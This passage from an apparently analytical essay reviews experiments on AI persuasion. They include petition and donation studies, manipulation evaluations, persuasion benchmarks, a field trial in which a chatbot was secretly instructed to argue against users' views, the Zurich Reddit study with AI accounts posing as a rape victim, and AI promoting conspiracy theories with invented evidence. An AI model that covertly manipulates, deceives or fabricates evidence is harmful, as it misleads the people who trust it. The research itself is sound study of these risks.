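Noise in the estimates also shrinks the measured correlation towards zero. Each condition in the first experiment had about 430 people, so chance would shift its signing estimate by roughly 2 percentage points. If the true effects differed by about the same amount, half of the variation between conditions would be noise. A true correlation of 0.5 would then be measured as about 0.35. The upper limit of 0.55 would correspond to a true correlation of nearly 0.8, so the first experiment doesn't rule out a strong link.

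The second experiment had about 1,000 people per strategy, and its noise is easier to judge. A test for differences in signing between strategies gave a chi-squared value of 22.4, compared with about 7 expected by chance, so by this measure a little under a third of the variation was noise. The attitude estimates can't have been much noisier, because they correlated at 0.85 with how much people reported learning. Correcting for noise in both measures raises the correlation of 0.18 only to about 0.26. Having only eight strategies is a bigger problem than the noise.

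A comparison that doesn't depend on counting conditions is more convincing. In the first experiment, AIs instructed to present facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for AIs given instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200. Yet signing rose by 12 percentage points with the facts and 13 with the random instructions. With about 2,100 people in each group, it is unlikely that the facts raised signing by more than 2 or 3 points over the random instructions. In the second experiment, the factual strategy was among the best of the eight at changing attitudes but the worst at collecting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with an average of about 20 for the others.

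Self-reported learning fit the same pattern. In both experiments, conditions in which people felt they had learned more also changed attitudes more (r = 0.87 and 0.85) but did not produce more signatures (r = −0.15 and −0.16). Hackenburg and colleagues explored these questions in the first experiment and preregistered them for the second, so the second result is stronger evidence than the first.

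Attitudes and signing may have diverged because they changed in different people. In another exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Someone who already rates a petition 7 out of 7 can't move up the scale but can still sign it. The team's checks suggested that this ceiling did not explain the divergence, but such a person would still appear unmoved in a study that measured only attitudes.

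Attitude studies can still be right about whether AI can persuade. All eight strategies in the second experiment increased signing, by 16.2 to 23.7 points. But the attitude scores did not predict which strategy would increase it most, and researchers often use such scores to compare models, prompts, or human and AI persuaders.

### Choosing which action to measure

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments that measured the beliefs and actions of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. They then talked with an AI that pushed one option or, in the control group, read cards that favoured one. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious, but participants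 believed they were spending real bonus money.

The table compares people who read the cards with people who talked to an AI told to use manipulation. The belief column includes only people who started out against the option the AI or the cards favoured.

| Area | Reversed their belief | Took a step without paying | Committed money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | 49% with AI, 31% with cards | Signed a petition: 40%, 34% | Donated: 15%, 12% |
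| Finance | 65%, 35% | Asked to see an adviser: 20%, 17% | Invested a bonus: 62%, 52% |
| Health | 55%, 46% | Asked to see an adviser: 21%, 20% | Paid for a trial: 11%, 10% |

The AI reversed significantly more beliefs than the cards did in all three areas. Of the six actions, only signing the petition and investing the bonus showed a significant difference, and neither of the health actions did.

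The health result adds little evidence that attitudes can change without actions changing, because the experiment would probably have found no effect on buying in any case. The AI tried to make people prefer one supplement to the other, and the researchers then offered them a trial of the one they had chosen. People who switch supplements have no obvious reason to be more willing to pay. The policy experiment, by contrast, built a link between attitude and action into its design. Participants saw a petition that matched their final opinion, so they could sign in favour of the AI's position only if they ended up agreeing with it.

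The UK petition experiments provide a fairer test because people got the same petition whether or not the AI had changed their minds.

### Debaters and fundraisers

Any request might have raised signing, so it helps to compare AI with human persuaders, who also make a request. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, made this comparison in four preregistered experiments, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

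| Human persuaders | Outcome | Effect of the humans (points) | Further effect of AI (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary participants | Agreement, 0 to 100 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | Agreement | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Agreement | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | Agreement | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | Agreement | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Professional canvassers | Share of a £1 bonus donated | 6.6 | 14.7 |

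The AI's lead over the debaters came largely from how much it could write. It replied almost at once with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Across the conditions, attitudes shifted more when the persuader made more factual claims, and the total number of claims predicted the size of the shift better than the number of accurate ones.

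The petition experiments had found that facts changed attitudes without increasing signatures, so an AI that changes attitudes more by supplying more claims might lose its advantage when the outcome is an action. The donation experiment tested this by having an AI compete with 18 professional canvassers to raise money for the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a company that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The interval for the difference between the two was 11 to 18 pence.

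The AI outperformed the canvassers on both attitudes and donations. This doesn't contradict the lack of correlation in the petition experiments, because those compared AIs with one another, and a scale that can't distinguish two similar AIs may still distinguish an AI from a person. For the donation test, the researchers switched the AI to instructions that had been found effective for actions in earlier work, so the results don't show that a single AI approach outperforms canvassers on both measures. Canvassers may also do worse when typing to strangers about a £1 bonus than they would in person.

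In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in the expert experiments again, for a follow-up they had not preregistered. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not clearly different from zero. Participants from the donation experiment received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave this time.

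A rating taken just after a conversation therefore overstated the lasting change in attitude almost sevenfold. This matters a great deal to someone worried about an election months away, but less for a donation or a signature, which still stands after the enthusiasm fades.

### Machines in place of people

Experiments on people are expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in signing between two AI models, researchers could need about 4,400 people per model. Some forms of manipulation would also be unethical to try on anyone. Many researchers and developers therefore use automated tests, in which language models act as both participant and examiner.

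A simulated persuadee is a language model instructed to play a person, such as someone who likes eating meat. The AI under test talks to it, and the score is the change in the persuadee's reported opinion or whether the persuadee agrees to a request. An AI judge is a model that reads a text or conversation and rates how persuasive it is. Both methods measure a model's response as a proxy for a change in human attitudes, which is itself a proxy for a change in behaviour.

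Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, checked the first of these substitutions using a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. They took 3,016 pairs of replies, one successful and one unsuccessful, and had eight language models play the original poster. The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, while random guessing would be wrong in 50%. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, were between 0.08 and 0.18. People might also struggle to guess from one post what would change a stranger's mind, so this doesn't show that the models are worse than human guessers. But models would have to do better than this for their simulated reactions to replace real ones.

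The models agreed with one another much more than with the people. Repeating a test with a different model as the simulated persuadee is therefore a weak check, because both models may make the same mistakes.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that simulated changes of mind differed significantly from real ones unless the researchers gave the models each person's actual starting opinion. Even then, the models tended to change their position more often and in smaller steps than people did, and they couldn't predict which comments people would find most convincing.

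AI judges have a different weakness. They are less accurate when the case is less obvious. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind used one to find manipulative tactics in the AI's replies. It was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples but 57.3% of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Human raters struggled with the harder set too. A few experts who labelled part of it agreed more with the AI judge than with ordinary raters, though not much with either.

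Even a perfect count of manipulative tactics would not measure how well they work. The judge found them in 30.3% of replies when the AI had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only a goal, but the two versions mostly changed beliefs and actions by similar amounts. With simulated participants, the rates were 64.5% and 22.3%. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the higher rates to differences in how real and simulated people converse.

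### Nine tests and seven winners

If automated tests measured a single ability to persuade, they should rank the same models in roughly the same order. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on fifteen models. The tasks ranged from rewriting a text to make it more persuasive to talking a simulated person into a donation. Wherever a test needed a persuadee or a judge, they used the same one, which should have made the rankings more likely to agree.

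Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Eight of the nine tests gave consistent results across the two halves of their items, and the rankings from those eight had an average correlation of 0.25. At that level, two tests would rank the persuasiveness of two models in the same order about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Correcting for noise raises the correlation only to 0.29. Most of the agreement came from the smallest models ranking near the bottom. Among the five most advanced models, the average correlation was 0.00.

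Refusals explain part of the disagreement. The researchers scored a refusal as zero, the same as an attempt that persuaded nobody. A model that refuses 30 of 50 tasks and succeeds at 18 of the other 20 would therefore score 36%, although it persuaded 90% of the time when it tried. A model that tries all 50 and succeeds at 25 would score 50%. Leaving out refusals raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34.

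Some refusals are harder to spot. In one test, models had to write a paragraph supporting a false claim, and GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the falsehood, it convinced the simulated persuadee 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. This comparison has a problem similar to differential attrition. If a model argues for only some of the claims, those may be the easier ones, so its success rate can't be compared directly with that of a model that argued for nearly all of them.

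Agreement between tests also seemed to depend on the kind of task. The five tests of ordinary argument agreed fairly well with one another, with an average correlation of 0.56, while the three reliable tests of manipulation averaged 0.03. Dementaviciute and colleagues call this pattern indicative because they tried 18 ways of grouping the tests and none remained significant after correction.

Tests can also agree for reasons other than persuasion. Scores on a test of arguing for a subjective claim correlated at 0.90 with scores on two general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, so such a test may mostly show which models are more capable overall.

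The team had human judgments for only one of the three tests that used an AI judge. In that test, the AI judge agreed with people 77% of the time about which of two texts was more persuasive. That rate is respectable, but nobody measured whether the texts had changed those people's minds.

### Test scores and release decisions

Developers use persuasion results to help decide whether a model is safe to release. Two of the nine tests came from OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models also commit to assessing the risk of harmful manipulation.

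Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, with alert thresholds meant to warn before a model becomes dangerous. For later versions, the company may use lighter checks that include automated benchmarks. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that the model was more effective at manipulation than material made without generative AI, but showed no significant increase over earlier models. The result stayed below the alert threshold for manipulation, which the company describes as exploratory. Google DeepMind judged the model acceptable to release after considering this and the other risks it tests for.

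The company based the manipulation result on experiments with people, which avoids the problems of simulating them. It also measured actions, which matters because it was ranking a new model against older ones, and attitudes did not predict that kind of ranking in the petition experiments. But some of the actions it chose did not follow from the beliefs the AI was trying to change, and the experiments could have missed a small increase.

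A low automated score is especially easy to misread when a model refuses tasks. A model that refuses to manipulate is safer for its ordinary users than one that tries and fails, but it may be far more dangerous if someone bypasses its safeguards. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend using several tasks that match the risk being assessed and reporting refusals separately from success. Developers can also test a model before its final safety training, when it refuses less, to measure its ability alone.

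When OpenAI downgraded persuasion in its safety framework in 2025, a safety researcher told Fortune (2025) anonymously that the risk is hard to evaluate before release and that it seemed reasonable to deal with it through the company's terms of service. The nine tests support the claim that the risk is hard to evaluate in advance. But relying on terms of service works only if the company can detect persuasion campaigns among its users, and if it uses an AI judge to do so, the hard cases will be a problem there too.

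## How large AI persuasion is in ordinary use

Nearly all the experiments on AI persuasion paid people to take part in a conversation. They show how much an AI can persuade people once it has their attention, but not how often it gets that attention when people use a chatbot for recipes and work emails. Pooling the experiments doesn't solve this problem, and the pooled results so far have been unreliable for other reasons too.

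### AI compared with human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies that compared persuasion by a language model with persuasion by people. The studies had 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was g = 0.02 (confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093), where g is d with a small correction for sample size. AI and people were therefore about equally persuasive on average, which doesn't mean that AI persuaded nobody. About three-quarters of the variation between the estimates can't be explained by chance (I² = 76%).

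Two checks for publication bias gave different results. Egger's test found that effect sizes varied with study size (p = 0.018), while trim-and-fill added no missing studies. Hölbling and colleagues concluded that the risk of bias was low, but 12 estimates are too few to tell, especially as five of the studies supplied two each. A single small study can skew Egger's test, and one small experiment here had an unusually large effect, possibly because it gave GPT-4 personal information about the people it was debating. Since a clear advantage for either AI or humans is publishable, the studies most likely to be missing are small ones that found little difference. Their absence would leave a gap in the middle of the funnel plot, which trim-and-fill would miss because it only detects gaps on one side. The missing studies would barely change the average effect, but leaving them out would make results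 look more varied than they are.

Hölbling and colleagues also tried to explain the variation. The model, the format and the topic made no significant difference when they tested each separately. In a combined regression, the three seemed to explain 82% of the variation between studies. That regression has six coefficients, a baseline and five differences, for 12 estimates. The shortage of data is even worse than this ratio suggests, because each of the seven studies used its own combination of features:

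| Model | Format | Topic | Estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 | Conversation | Quiz | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 | Conversation | Politics | 2 |
| GPT-4 | Conversation | Politics | 2 |
| GPT-4 | Single message | Health | 2 |
| GPT-3 | Single message | Propaganda | 1 |
| GPT-3 | Single message | Health | 2 |
| GPT-3 or 3.5 | Single message | Politics | 2 |

Six coefficients can fit seven study averages closely whatever the real causes are. Only GPT-4 was tested in both conversations and single messages, and its conversations were about politics while its single messages were about health. The regression therefore has to use the GPT-3 studies to estimate the difference between politics and health before it can estimate the advantage of conversation, which it puts at 0.49. It also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn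 that the model may be overfitted, but Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, states without qualification that these three features account for most of the variation.

The models in the table are also old. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and the newest model they covered was Claude 3.7. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) reports contests in which AI beat elite debaters. Those contests used models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, according to Linch's *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026).

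A later meta-analysis did find an advantage for AI. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) had a team of AI agents carry out the whole analysis, from search to report. The agents pooled 20 estimates from eight studies and got g = 0.143 (0.059 to 0.226). Five of the eight were also in the earlier meta-analysis. The results differ partly because the agents allowed comparisons with control messages that no human persuader had written, and because one study they added measured which messages people preferred rather than which persuaded them. Even where the two analyses used the same results, the extracted effect sizes correlated at only 0.69.

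Taherinezhad and colleagues, including two of the three researchers behind the earlier meta-analysis, call the conclusions broadly similar because the averages differ by less than 0.20. By that standard, an average of −0.17, which favours humans, would also count as similar to the original 0.02. The newer figure is more plausible for current models, but we can't tell from either synthesis how much AI persuades people who didn't sign up to be persuaded.

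### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

To find that out, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built their own chatbot and let people use it for whatever they liked. They describe the experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. After about four weeks of use, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to three groups:

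- **Hidden persuasion (1,422 people).** For eight weeks, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone.
- **Control (1,106 people).** The chatbot had no such instructions. In the final survey, these people had a neutral conversation with an AI.
- **One overt conversation (632 people).** These people used the same unmodified chatbot for eight weeks. In the final survey, they had one conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view of basic income.

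The hidden instructions allowed the chatbot to raise basic income only when a conversation already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty, and then at most once, in one or two sentences. For example, someone who asked how to budget after losing a job might get a budget followed by a remark about basic income.

Velez and colleagues made such openings more common than usual. They chose a policy related to everyday money problems, paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, and in September added news stories and conversation starters that led towards the subject. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the hidden group's conversations, and four in ten people in the group never encountered it. Over eight weeks, the chatbot argued its assigned side in an average of 1.2 conversations per participant.

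At the end, 81% of each group answered three questions about basic income. Hidden persuasion had moved attitudes towards the chatbot's side by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), with a confidence interval from just below zero to 0.069. This result is significant because the researchers had preregistered a one-sided test (p = 0.025). One overt conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD (0.305 to 0.412). On a yes-or-no version of the policy question, hidden persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation shifted them by 21.

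A trial this size would normally be too small to detect an effect of 0.034 SD, but Velez and colleagues had measured each person's view of the policy six times before the persuasion began. Adjusting for those answers and a few other characteristics roughly halved the margin of error, about as much as quadrupling the sample would have.

Participants consented to a study in which they might encounter persuasive information, but the consent form, as the paper describes it, didn't mention that the chatbot would argue against their views. Review boards at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt from full review. The paper doesn't mention telling participants afterwards what the chatbot had done, which they would need to know to reconsider any opinion it had changed. Warning participants about persuasive information also makes the test slightly unrealistic, because a company secretly influencing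 its users wouldn't warn them.

Linch describes a study in which researchers in Zurich ran GPT-4o accounts, without warning users, on the Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts did about as well as the top 2% of human users, and some posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. Linch considers the deception realistic because dishonest persuaders would do the same. But the forum's members had asked for arguments, so the study doesn't show how persuasion works on people who haven't. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash.

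### Why one conversation did ten times as much

The hidden and overt conversations differed in several ways, and the design cleanly separates only the number of people the arguments reached. Assignment to the hidden group raised the share of people who encountered at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the effect on them was 0.034/0.51, or about 0.07 SD. Limited reach therefore accounts for a factor of two, and something else must account for the remaining factor of five.

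| Who the estimate describes | Effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone assigned to hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| People the hidden arguments reached | 0.068 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| The same, with an opening in the week before the survey | 0.087 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| The same, with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Everyone assigned to one overt conversation | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 |

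**Fading** could account for part of it. The overt group answered the questions right after the conversation, while the hidden group might have read its last argument weeks earlier. The effect was larger among people who had recently given the chatbot an opening to argue, as we would expect if it fades. But Velez and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the results, the timing was not randomised, and the intervals overlap.

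A pilot on the same platform provides better evidence that the effect fades. For about a week in July, researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue to half the participants that social media is good for mental health, and to give the other half a balanced account. The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.17 SD during that week, 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 about nine weeks after the instructions ended.

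No one knows whether the overt effect lasts. The researchers planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the hidden effect was so small. That was unfortunate, because the overt effect was large and whether it lasts matters just as much to the comparison. If it shrank to about a seventh within months, as AI's effect did after the contests with expert persuaders, only 0.05 SD would remain, though the hidden effect would presumably fade too.

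Dose means both the number of persuasive conversations and the amount of persuasion in each. When the chatbot brought up basic income, the sentences naming it totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. Nobody randomised the length, so its effect is unknown.

Velez and colleagues replayed people's earlier chats to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The top third went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third was no more persuaded. The researchers see this as a sign that the message itself was weak. However, the test had little chance of detecting an effect of the extra conversations. If every conversation had the same effect, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, and the margin of error on that difference is roughly 0.09 SD.

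The effect of subtlety can't be separated from that of length, because the hidden arguments were both brief and undeclared. Secrecy alone is unlikely to explain the weak effect, since people often resist persuasion they notice, and participants noticed the overt attempt far more. They rated the overtly persuasive AI 1.55 SD more likely than the neutral one to be trying to persuade them, compared with 0.13 SD for the AI with hidden instructions. Having another group read the same 54 words, with a label saying that the chatbot was arguing for one side, would show what secrecy contributes.

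Demand effects could have inflated the overt result. The overt group answered the same three questions immediately before and after talking to an AI with an obvious aim, so participants who wanted to cooperate knew which way to change their answers. The hidden group had far fewer clues about which answers were expected. The trial didn't measure demand effects, so we can't tell how much of the result came from participants giving the answers they thought were wanted.

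### Captive audiences

**Forced exposure** is the oldest explanation. In 1959 the psychologist Carl Hovland tried to explain why experiments found large attitude changes when surveys of real campaigns found small ones. One reason he gave was that an experiment has a captive audience, while people outside it mostly encounter messages they already agree with. Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson later let participants in television experiments switch from partisan news to entertainment, and found that partisan news had less effect when people could avoid it. Velez and colleagues cite both works and see their own result as the same problem in a new medium.

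Users usually choose what they discuss with a chatbot. The field experiment's paper cites an analysis by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, of American conversations in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including what a campaign pays to reach people, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. That saving is surprisingly small, given that an AI conversation costs almost nothing to produce.

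The average effect on all users is the share of users reached multiplied by the effect on those users. Survey experiments set the share at 100%. If only 5% of users ever had a full conversation with an AI arguing for a policy, an effect of 0.36 SD on them would average 0.018 SD across all users.

Forcing exposure also changes who gets the message, which can bias the result in either direction. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics with a chatbot to be politically engaged and hard to persuade. But in experiments on emotional support by Shi and colleagues, AI did better with people who had chosen it. The field experiment can't show which pattern applies to political persuasion, because it didn't ask participants whether they wanted the overt conversation. Asking them first, as Shi and colleagues did, would help to settle this.

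### Where persuasion could be larger

Tadepalli argues that the persuasive power found in studies has not appeared in the real world, and Linch gives apparent real-world effects more weight than experiments. The lack of visible effects is good evidence against enormous effects but poor evidence against small ones. A shift of 1 percentage point could decide a close election, yet nobody would notice it without a randomised trial. A trial that didn't measure participants beforehand would need about 13,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 SD.

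A less restrained company might also achieve more. The July pilot moved attitudes five times as far as the main experiment, in about a week. The chatbot had instructions to make the full case for social media, leave out the harms and steer web searches towards favourable sources. The pilot wasn't preregistered and covered a different topic, but it suggests that the main experiment's effect on views of basic income was small partly because its instructions were gentler. A company could also leave such instructions in place for years, with new arguments replacing old ones as they faded.

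Velez and colleagues think that fear of losing customers would discourage this. People in the hidden group said they were less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it (0.11 SD on each), but they trusted it as much as everyone else did. They also sent about as many messages (4 fewer per person, with an interval from 14.5 fewer to 6.5 more), so the deterrent looks weaker in the logs than in the survey.

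Better models would make each argument more persuasive, but wouldn't create more openings to use one. In an earlier test with 1,000 people, an overt conversation about basic income with Claude Sonnet 5 moved attitudes by 0.82 SD, compared with 0.56 SD for DeepSeek V3.2, the default model in the field experiment. If hidden arguments improved in proportion, the 0.034 effect would rise to 0.05. Training a model specifically to persuade could increase the effect further, since the experiment used only written instructions.

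Basic income may not be typical of other topics either. Velez and colleagues chose it partly because opinions on it should be easy to change, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. But people have no firm opinion on many topics. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could substantially raise or lower belief in conspiracy theories that people were unsure about, although its participants were also assigned their conversations. Attitude scales may also miss changes in behaviour, as in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

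Limited reach matters least when people ask for advice, because the influence comes with the answer they wanted. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports experiments in which people chose a sponsored book 61% of the time when a chatbot actively promoted it, 41% when the promotion was subtle, and 22% in the condition with the lowest rate. Subtle promotion was associated with a difference of 19 percentage points from that lowest rate, compared with 1 point for hidden arguments about basic income. Choosing a book matters much less than changing a political opinion, but people consult chatbots about many small purchases.

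An AI can also influence people even when it isn't told to persuade them. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) describes a trial with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom were randomly assigned to talk to an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances. Most asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged.

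## Conspiracy beliefs and delusions in conversations with AI

In experiments, a chatbot can talk people out of a conspiracy theory or into one in a few minutes. Some users and their families have reported that months of conversation with a chatbot fed severe delusions. The experiments can establish cause and effect, but only for short conversations with ordinary volunteers. The reports describe far worse harm, but they can't show how common it is or whether the chatbot caused it.

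### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), each participant chose a conspiracy theory they found credible and described it, along with the evidence that had convinced them. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), with 50 meaning uncertain. The researchers excluded anyone who rated it below 50.

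The researchers randomly assigned 60% of the remaining participants to discuss the theory with the model. The model had their reasons and their rating, along with instructions to persuade them out of the belief. The control group talked to it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. After three rounds, or about eight minutes, everyone rated the same sentence again.

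In the first study, belief fell 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group (confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, it fell 12.3 points more. The researchers contacted the first study's participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. The result also held when they assumed the 14% who missed the follow-up had returned to their original ratings.

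These figures predate a correction. In 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the article. According to Phelan's summary, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the analysis had not applied the screening criteria as the article described, and a code-merging error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers reported that their corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data files, which reduce the sample from 2,190 to 2,094 and still show belief falling by about 20% of its starting level. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. The errors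 therefore seem to have changed the details but not the main finding.

### Talking people into one

Costello and a partly different team then tested whether AI could also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, initially rating their belief between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. In all but the third experiment, they allowed the AI to invent evidence.

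| AI | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to support it, so that group's belief in it fell by 14.0 points. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting a theory, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory instead. But it could still mislead people by using true facts selectively.

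In the first experiment, arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for one moved only 7% that far, a difference the averages don't show.

None of the four experiments included a group that had a neutral conversation, so random assignment establishes only the gap between the two groups, which was 25.7 points in the first experiment. Dividing that gap into a rise of 13.6 and a fall of 12.1 assumes that belief would otherwise have stayed the same. This assumption is reasonable because belief barely changed in the 2024 control groups, but those groups consisted of believers, while the people in these experiments were undecided. A study republished by Brewminate found that people's belief in a conspiracy theory weakened when they were prompted to reflect on it, with or without a chatbot. If that happened here, the table overstates the effect of arguments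 against a theory and understates the effect of arguments for it.

The standardised effects also look larger than they should, because the researchers admitted only people in the middle of the scale, so the first ratings had a standard deviation (SD) of about 11 points. The rise of 13.6 points is therefore reported as 1.19 SD, which would be enormous for a persuasion study. With an SD of 26, the same rise would be about 0.5 SD.

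After the AI had argued for a theory, participants read a notice that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a second AI that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level.

Before and after the conversation, people in the fourth experiment also wrote a mock social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people likely to post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share likely to post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for the theory, the share likely to post in support rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was significant.

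### Whether a moved slider is a changed belief

One participant in the second experiment was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. In a single session, this person rated the idea at 49 before the conversation, 99 after the AI had argued for it and 10 after the correction. Someone who moves that far twice may be repeating the side they heard last, and we can't tell from these ratings what they will think a week later.

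Demand effects are a concern here, as in the political persuasion experiments. Costello and colleagues reply that the pressure to please was the same for beliefs and for posts, yet arguing for a theory changed only beliefs. This isn't very convincing, because people may be happy to please a researcher by moving a slider but reluctant to put their name to a conspiracy theory, even in a mock post. Arguing against a theory also made people whose belief had not fallen less willing to share it. They could have become more cautious, or they could have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

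*Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people that varied features of the debunking conversation, provides better evidence against demand effects. Later work by the same researchers cites it as showing that debunking works mainly through facts and evidence. If people were only trying to please the AI, an AI without facts should have done about as well. The two-month follow-up is also evidence against demand effects, since the wish to please an AI should weaken long after the conversation. Demand effects are hardest to rule out for the correction, because people had just confirmed that they had probably been exposed to false claims.

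The wording of the sentence that people rated is a separate problem, because an AI wrote it. Suppose someone thinks officials hid embarrassing facts about the Kennedy assassination, but the AI writes that the government planned the killing. The person might agree at first and then, after eight minutes of careful discussion, notice that the sentence claims more than they believe. Their rating would fall even though their belief had not changed. In the 2026 experiments, the AI phrased a few sentences in favour of the official account, and the researchers had to reverse those scores.

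Questions with fixed wording make this explanation less likely. In the first 2024 study, 303 people had chosen a theory that closely resembled one on a standard questionnaire, and the conversation lowered their belief in the questionnaire's version by 12.0 points. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested debunking within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Belief fell by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation, both on people's own theories and on a fixed question about a cover-up. On people's own theories, the AI lowered belief by about 6 points more than a list of the known facts did.

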